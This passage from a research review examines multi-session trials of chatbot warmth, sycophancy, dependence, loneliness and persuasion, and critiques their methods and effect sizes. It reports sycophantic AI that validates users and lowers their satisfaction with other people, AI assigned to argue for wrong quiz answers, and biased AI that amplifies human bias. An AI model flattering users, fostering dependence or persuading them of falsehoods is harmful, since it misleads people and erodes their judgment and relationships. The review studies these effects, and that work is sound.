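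These slopes come from a statistical model that assumes a constant rate of change, which can't continue forever. At that rate, the warm model's advantage would disappear around session 32. If it instead shrank by a constant percentage each session, it would halve about every 14 sessions and still be more than 2 points at session 32. A month is too short to tell which pattern the decline follows.

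Mood followed a similar pattern. People felt an average of 2.5 points better after talking to the warm model than after talking to the cold one, but the warm model improved their mood less as the month went on.

The topic of conversation had an even less stable effect. In the first session, people found emotional conversations more engaging than political ones, but the difference was gone by about session 13. The table shows how several gaps between randomly assigned groups changed. I calculated the two final values marked with an asterisk from the fitted slopes. The last two rows start after the first week because the researchers asked those questions only on Fridays.

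| Gap between groups (points) | First measurement | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging: warm minus cold | 11 | 4 |
| Engaging: emotional minus political topics | 2.6 | −1.6* |
| Likeable: emotional minus political topics | 3.9 | 0.1* |
| Relying on the AI: emotional minus political topics | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts: emotional minus political topics | 4.2 | 9.3 |

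A study of the first session alone would have overstated how much people go on enjoying a warm chatbot or an emotional chat. It would also have missed the growth in reliance, which Kirk and colleagues measured by asking whether people had acted on the AI's advice and whether they wished they could talk to it between sessions. These are some of the best results in the study for judging cumulative influence, because random assignment made the groups comparable and everyone answered at the same times. They also show that the effect on one outcome can shrink while the effect on another grows over the same sessions.

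### Liking less, wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing pull towards a game he enjoys less and less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a mild form of this split emerged over the four weeks.

The main measure of wanting was sadness at parting. Every Friday, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was about 6 points higher with the warm model, and it rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot. It rose slightly faster with warmer models, by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, which was only just statistically significant.

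However, the final week drove this rise. People responded to the same statement each Friday, but on the first three they faced a weekend without the chatbot, and on the fourth they faced losing it for good. Someone whose attachment had stopped growing after the first week could still feel sadder on the last day, and someone with a warmer chatbot might have more to lose.

Some of the sadness may have come from losing a daily routine and a source of income rather than from the AI's personality, since it also rose among people with the cold model, who lost both too. The researchers could have separated these explanations by randomly assigning people to stop after one, two, three or four weeks, so that participants said a permanent goodbye after different amounts of exposure.

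People outside paid studies do grieve for chatbots. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes Julian De Freitas and his colleagues' analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts. After an update removed erotic roleplay from the companion app Replika, the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13% to 38%. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly colder GPT-5, the share in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. People who post there are probably unusually heavy users, and the posts don't show how many sessions they needed to become attached. But the posts fit the idea that sadness jumps when people lose access, which would explain the sadness on the last Friday without any steady growth before it.

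A second measure also supports the claim about wanting, and it doesn't depend on the last-week wording. Before and after the month, people rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Those with the warm model ended 5.83 points higher than those with the cold one, after adjusting for their earlier answers, and those assigned emotional topics ended 7.5 points higher than those assigned political ones. This is good evidence that a month of sessions can change what people intend to do. It doesn't show when the change happened, because the researchers asked only at the start and the end, and it doesn't show whether people later acted on those intentions.

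As sadness rose, people felt less understood. Agreement with statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me" fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models. Over the whole month, the warm model still scored much higher on these statements, by about 10 points. We would expect people to feel more understood as a friendship grows, so this decline is a better sign than the sadness in the last week that the connection was weakening.

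### Is this dependence?

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which they call signals of dependency formation. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discuss emotional topics with a warm model are compared with people who discuss politics with a cold one.

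The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. It also relies on the sadness ratings, and the last Friday could have pushed many people into the "wanting more" half. The difference between the warm and cold groups is still informative because both had the same last Friday, but the 23% is a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent.

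*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses the word "dependence" more strictly, only for cases with impaired control or harm to a person's functioning. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found that the studies fall short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In classic attachment theory, distress at separation is only one of four signs of attachment. The others are wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and using them as a secure base for exploring the world.

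By these standards, the trial doesn't show dependence. Participants couldn't lose control of their use, because the researchers set the number of sessions. Kirk and colleagues say that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm, and that their findings may be better described as AI use crowding out healthier activities.

### One session against twenty

Comparing the two trials seems to give a second point on the dose-response curve, which one-session studies lack. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether AI systems are conscious, have feelings, know that they exist, and can feel pain or pleasure. They combined the answers into one score from 0 to 100. The table shows the difference between the warm and cold models on this score and on participants' wish for future companionship.

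| Outcome | After 20 sessions | After one session |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is conscious | 4.93 points | 0.88 points (not significant) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 points | 1.29 points (not significant) |

Kirk and colleagues infer that it takes repeated interactions to change people's beliefs about AI in general, but the difference in timing between the two trials undermines this. The one-session group answered questions about these beliefs only after five weeks, never on the day of the conversation. A single conversation might have changed their beliefs just as much, and the change might have worn off by the time they were asked.

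If one session also raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.93 points, the effect would have had to halve about 2.5 times to fall to 0.88 points in 35 days, which is a half-life of 14 days. The same calculation gives 16 days for the intention to seek companionship. Both half-lives are a little shorter than the 22 days implied by the follow-up of GPT-4o's political arguments, and much longer than the four days for presidential advertisements. They are quite plausible, so the results could have occurred without any accumulation.

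The next table shows how much the answer depends on the half-life. Its figures are estimates of the effect right after one session, calculated from the 0.88 points taken at face value.

| Half-life | Implied effect right after one session | Effect of 20 sessions relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5.0 points | about the same |
| 22 days | 2.7 points | 1.9 times |
| 109 days | 1.1 points | 4.5 times |
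| No fading | 0.88 points | 5.6 times |

The comparison doesn't show whether the effect builds steadily, levels off after the first session, or does something in between, because the one-session estimate of 0.88 is very uncertain. In every row, 20 sessions have far less than 20 times the effect of one, which would suggest that the effect levels off. But judging by the p-value reported for the 0.88, the true figure could be anywhere from about −1.2 to 2.9. If it were 0.25 and didn't fade, 20 sessions adding the same amount each would produce 5 points, very close to the 4.93 in the month-long trial.

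A significant result in one trial and a non-significant one in the other also don't prove that the two effects differ. The effects on belief in AI consciousness probably do differ, even allowing for a generous margin of error. The effects on the intention to seek companionship differ by about 4.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4.7 points either way, so that difference could be due to chance. The one-session trial's estimate for this intention was noisier because the trial had no earlier ratings to adjust for.

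The researchers also did not randomise people between the two trials. People who sign up to chat every weekday for a month may be keener on AI than those who sign up for one session and a later survey. Because each figure in the table is a difference between randomly assigned groups within one trial, this would distort the comparison between the trials only if keener people also responded more strongly to the AI's warmth.

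It is a bigger problem for the goodbye measure. At the end of the participants' last session, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and the reported odds ratio of 2.02 implies about 28% in the one-session trial. Both groups chose right after a conversation, so fading can't explain the gap, but differences between the two groups of volunteers could.

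A warmer model also made people more likely to say goodbye, but only in the month-long trial, which is some evidence that warmth has this effect only after repeated conversations. The pattern was irregular, though, because many people said goodbye to the coldest model, and overall the warm and cold models didn't differ significantly. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

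A later follow-up of the month-long group would also show how much of the month's effects lasted, which nobody knows. Even if 20 sessions shifted people's beliefs about AI consciousness more than one session would have, the whole shift might have disappeared by the end of the summer.

Seeing the AI as a friend developed differently. Each Friday, people rated it on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", and the warm model scored 14.5 points higher, one of the largest effects in the study. The gap was there on the first Friday, after five sessions, and showed no significant trend afterwards, so the effect levelled off somewhere between the first session and the fifth. For this outcome, a study lasting a few days might well have given the same answer as one lasting a month.

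### No benefit to emotional or social health

Falling enjoyment would be less of a concern if people kept returning to a chatbot because it made their lives better. The researchers tested whether it did with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

After a month, average emotional health was the same with the warm and cold models, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). Despite the better mood after each chat, these intervals are narrow enough to rule out more than a very small average benefit from the warm model's friendliness over the month.

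People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this was more a missed benefit than a harm, because compared with the one-session group, people who talked about politics had improved, while people who talked about their feelings had stayed about the same. That explanation relies on comparing the two trials again. The paper also gives the improvement as 0.09 standard deviations with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, and one of these numbers is probably a misprint because the interval is so lopsided.

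The trial did not randomly assign anyone to go without the chatbot for the month, so it can't show whether daily conversations are better or worse than none. Fréget, Reshef and Senik included that comparison in a French trial of daily personal conversations and found that loneliness rose (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The French trial had more than 12,000 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

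### An older model and paid conversations

Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose activations they could change, which ruled out the leading commercial systems. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024 and which was already well behind the best models when the trials took place. A newer model might hold people's interest for longer because its replies have more substance, or it might make warmth feel more natural and so move the peak above λ = 0.5. The number of sessions before the appeal faded is therefore unlikely to be the same for today's chatbots. The general pattern, that novelty wears off but practical usefulness does not, seems less dependent on the model.

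Payment probably matters more, because it gave people who had grown bored of the warm model a reason to keep talking to it. In ordinary use, many of them might have stopped, and the remaining users would have looked more enthusiastic.

Kirk and colleagues first posted the study as a preprint in December 2025 and have since revised it, but no journal version seems to have appeared. Every week, participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. They also rated their support for the policy discussed before and after each political conversation. These data are the study's most relevant to persuasion, but the researchers have kept their analysis of the AI's influence on beliefs and behaviour for a separate paper. That paper could show whether the AI is as persuasive in the fourth week as in the first.

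## What have other multi-session AI experiments found?

Besides being warm every day, a chatbot can keep telling its users that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested how three weeks of such agreement affects people's relationships with friends and family.

### Three weeks of agreement

The trial covered 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Three randomly assigned groups discussed personal problems with an AI system in 12 sessions, four a week. One group talked to a sycophantic AI that supported their views, another to a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the third to a challenging AI that questioned their reasoning. A control group had no sessions and only filled in the first and last surveys.

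All three AI systems ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Language models tend to flatter users by default, so the researchers used a second pass to remove any praise or agreement from the neutral AI's replies. Participants chose their topics from a list of 16, most of which involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Agreement can do harm in such cases, so the AI systems probably differed more in this trial than they would in chats about cover letters.

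Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. The weekly ratings don't show a gradual shift, although Ibrahim and colleagues write that users "became" nearly as likely to turn to the sycophantic AI as to people close to them.

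The early shift could still be the combined effect of several sessions, because people had already had about four by the first weekly rating. Suppose 12 sessions are spread over 21 days and each has the same effect, which fades with a half-life of 3 days. In the simplest accumulation model, the total reaches 80% of its final level after four sessions and levels off at three times the effect of one session. With an effect this small, the trial could easily miss the remaining growth. A rating after the first session would have helped, as would a follow-up a few weeks after the last.

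After every session, people also rated how well the AI understood them. These ratings rose slightly with both the neutral and the sycophantic AI, but they started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. This is better evidence of a growing effect, because random assignment made the two groups comparable. The AI kept no memory of earlier sessions, so it can't have got to know people better. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood as the weeks went on. That trial used a different model and had half its participants discuss politics, and either difference might explain the opposite trend.

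Feeling understood was the only session rating that rose. Others, such as people's mood after the chat and how certain they felt, stayed level or fell slightly.

### Less satisfied with other people

People with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI (d = 0.20). They didn't spend less time with others. The satisfaction scores are averages for the whole trial, so they don't show whether the difference widened from week to week.

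The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result is more tentative than one for a primary outcome. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The other three were how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above the average person.

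Ibrahim and colleagues propose that feeling effortlessly understood by an AI makes ordinary conversations seem disappointing. Participants who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

That analysis is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap includes people's ratings of how well others understand them. People who feel misunderstood by their friends will probably enjoy seeing them less, whatever the AI does. How well people felt the AI understood them did not by itself account for the lower satisfaction.

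Ibrahim and colleagues tested a more obvious explanation, that a sycophantic AI takes the user's side in quarrels and so leaves her thinking worse of everyone else. In a test on another 1,099 people, they found no increase in how much participants blamed the other person. But each participant had only one conversation, a limitation the paper criticises in earlier research, so the test can't rule out that a dozen conversations would have this effect.

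The trial's main comparisons are between the sycophantic and the neutral AI, so they measure the effect of agreement rather than the effect of talking to a chatbot for three weeks. If both AIs changed people's social lives in the same way, these comparisons would not show it.

Outside a trial, people can also choose how much agreement they get. In a separate experiment, 500 people chatted briefly with all three AI systems, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say they chose their system because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

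### Ratings that rise in every group

Trends were steeper in the five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues. With each daily session, people felt 0.15 points closer to the chatbot, found it 0.14 points more useful, and became 0.08 points more willing to take its advice. By the fifth day, closeness was therefore about 0.6 points higher than on the first.

All the participants talked to a chatbot, so there is no unexposed group to compare these increases with. Growing familiarity with the questions is unlikely to have caused them, because participants rated the chatbot's replies as about equally appropriate throughout.

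The daily change of topic is a bigger problem, because the paper's list of topics runs from the values that make a healthy relationship to an old hurt and a difficult conversation. If people followed that order, the topics alone could have made them feel closer to the chatbot. Giving each participant the topics in a random order would solve this.

The trial randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot or one that remembered earlier sessions. The number of personal disclosures in people's messages rose by about 0.16 per session with the ordinary chatbot and by about 0.25 with the one that had memory. People who used the chatbot with memory did not feel closer to it or describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were telling it more. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

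After the five days, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people than before the study. The exception was the group whose chatbot knew personal details from a survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a human adviser, but they didn't test this explanation.

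The loss of comfort with human advice is in the same direction as the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because it comes mostly from a before-and-after comparison with no unexposed group.

### Four weeks with a choice of dose

A longer trial has the same gap. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to typed chat, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

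On average, people became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. They first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

Participants were told to talk for five minutes a day and could continue for longer, but most did not go far beyond that. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and changed little over the month, so there is no sign that people formed a habit of using the chatbot more. This may not apply to ordinary use, because the five-minute instruction gave everyone a natural place to stop.

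A few people talked for much longer, up to about 28 minutes a day on average. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness during the month could have caused the heavy use.

Fang and colleagues conclude that people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, at the same amount of daily use. But voice users spent longer with the chatbot, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so adjusting for daily use can distort the randomised comparison.

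Suppose lonely people use a chatbot for five minutes if they type and ten if they talk to an engaging voice, while people who aren't lonely talk to the voice for five. Comparing everyone who spent five minutes would mean comparing lonely text users with voice users who aren't lonely, so the voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly solves this problem, but comparing the groups without adjusting for time would avoid it.

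### Opinions that stay put

These trials mostly measured feelings and relationships. *Talk2AI* collected data on opinions about public issues from 770 Italian adults, who had one conversation a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation) and the same model (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, or one from Mistral) throughout.

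In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), people rated from 1 to 100 after each conversation how strongly they still held their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. The paper reports that convictions were largely stable. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, although many said the conversations had changed their views to some extent.

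The stability is hard to interpret because the study had no group without an AI. People also gave their first rating only after the first conversation, so the data can't show whether that conversation had the largest effect, as the first exposure did in the experiments on repeated claims.

The analysis could also miss a slow change. Carrillo and colleagues sorted the conviction ratings into five bands and found that people stayed in the same band more often than they would if their later ratings were shuffled. This shows that strongly convinced people tend to stay more convinced than others, but the average could still drift. If everyone lost 2 points a week, they would be 6 points lower by the fourth rating, but most people in the band from 60 to 90 would still be in it.

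The set-up also helped users resist the AI. Early in each conversation, the website offered them ready-made openings for telling the AI it was wrong or asking whether it was sure. The AI had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and never let her change the subject, but it had no instruction to argue for a particular side. An AI that agrees with someone about climate change may criticize her reasoning without giving her any reason to change her conclusion. Four sessions with a chatbot instructed to persuade, as the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were, could have a very different effect.

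According to the title of the analysis, AI systems persuade only susceptible people. Its evidence is that people who trusted AI more, and who were more agreeable and extraverted, reported larger changes in their views. This is a correlation with self-reported change, and an agreeable person may be more willing to tell researchers that a conversation changed her mind. The question also doesn't show the direction of the change, so someone who became surer of her view might give a high rating.

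People differed fairly consistently in how much change they reported. A statistical model with information about the people and their conversations explained 17% of the variation, and 55% when it also allowed each person to have their own typical level. Some people may be easier to persuade every week, or they may just use the slider differently.

Selective drop-out could have distorted the results of *Talk2AI* much more than those of the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. In *Talk2AI*, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered (31%) completed all four conversations, whereas about 84% of those assigned to an AI in the trial completed all 12 sessions.

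Studies of political attitudes can also be called "longitudinal" without repeating the conversation. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) uses the term for an experiment in which Democrats had a single five-minute chat. Some talked with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, and others discussed whether cats or dogs are better.

### Ten questions in a row

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of influence weakening with repetition, though only within a single session. In the main study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for success. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue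 for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

Overall, people gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave around 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success did not change over the quiz. In a second study, DeepSeek V3's success also fell, by 0.8 points per question.

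Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, and those Claude tried to mislead got 55.1% right, so its deception lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by 1.58 points with each question. If the fall was steady and people taking the quiz alone did about equally well throughout, the loss of accuracy shrank from about 22 points on the first question to 8 on the last.

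When Claude argued for the right answer, it raised accuracy by about 12 points on average. The benefit fell from about 14 points to 10, but that decline was too small to distinguish from no change.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to distrust the AI when they caught it arguing for something false. After people had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their rate of agreeing with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference. This comparison supports the conclusion. People who spot errors probably know more and would be harder to persuade anyway, but that should be true whoever the persuader is.

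Tiredness with the AI's style may also have contributed. In an analysis by another AI model, Claude and DeepSeek repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices much more than the human persuaders did. If style were the main reason, though, we would expect a clearer decline on the questions where Claude was right.

The quiz measures b, the effect of each exposure in the accumulation model, because each question was about a different fact and no single opinion could build up. It shows that b can shrink quickly when users have reasons to distrust an AI. Most people's chatbots are not wrong about half the time, as the quiz's AI was, so ordinary users would have reason to distrust them less often. A chatbot that is usually right could even become more influential with use, including when it is wrong.

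### Errors that people don't notice

The opposite can happen when an AI's error is too small to catch. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In these experiments, interacting with a biased AI increased people's own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did.

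In this loop, AI systems that learn from human judgments tend to exaggerate any bias in them, and people who use the AI then take on some of the exaggerated bias. For example, suppose managers reject 55% of borderline job applicants when 50% would be fair. A program trained on their decisions might reject 65%, and managers who work with it might move to 60%. If their new decisions then train the next program, it starts from a larger bias than the first.

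Glickman and Sharot call this a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. They also report that people often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them, which made them more susceptible. In the quiz, by contrast, people could sometimes see that the AI was wrong, and its influence declined. Whether repetition strengthens or weakens an error's effect may therefore depend largely on how noticeable the error is.

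According to The Debrief, people were less influenced by the AI's judgments when the researchers told them that the judgments came from another person. Interacting with an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

These results are about how a bias spreads step by step between people and AI systems, and they don't show how one person's judgment would change over months of ordinary chats. However, a similar loop can form even if the AI isn't retrained, because a change in someone's opinion can change what she asks the chatbot next.

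### Comparing the time courses

Perceived usefulness of the AI rose over the five daily sessions of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, but ratings of how helpful the conversations were did not rise over the 12 sessions of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Both results could be explained if ratings climb during the first few sessions and then level off. This is only a guess, because the trials used different chatbots, topics and questions, but it is a reason not to assume that a trend seen over five days would continue for a year.

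The choice of model could also affect these trends. Three of the studies used GPT-4o, which was already old when Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 have all been followed by stronger models. A more accurate model would give people fewer errors to catch, so its influence might decline more slowly than in the quiz. It might also reach its full effect in fewer sessions.

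The table shows how each outcome changed with repeated exposure. The last column gives the comparison group for judging whether the AI's behaviour caused the pattern.

| Outcome | Study | Exposure | Course over time | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for AI advice over advice from close people | Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Early shift, then held | Neutral AI |
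| Feeling understood by the AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Grew, faster with sycophantic AI | Neutral AI |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Lower on average, trend unclear | Neutral AI |
| Closeness to the AI and its perceived usefulness | Akbulut and colleagues | 5 sessions in 5 days | Grew | None without a chatbot |
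| Loneliness | Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Shrank very slightly | None without a chatbot |
| Minutes of use per day | Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Held | None without a chatbot |
| Conviction about a public issue | Carrillo and colleagues | 4 weekly sessions | Largely held | None without a chatbot |
| Giving the answer the AI argued for | Liu and colleagues | 10 questions in one session | Shrank, mainly when the AI was wrong | Human persuaders |
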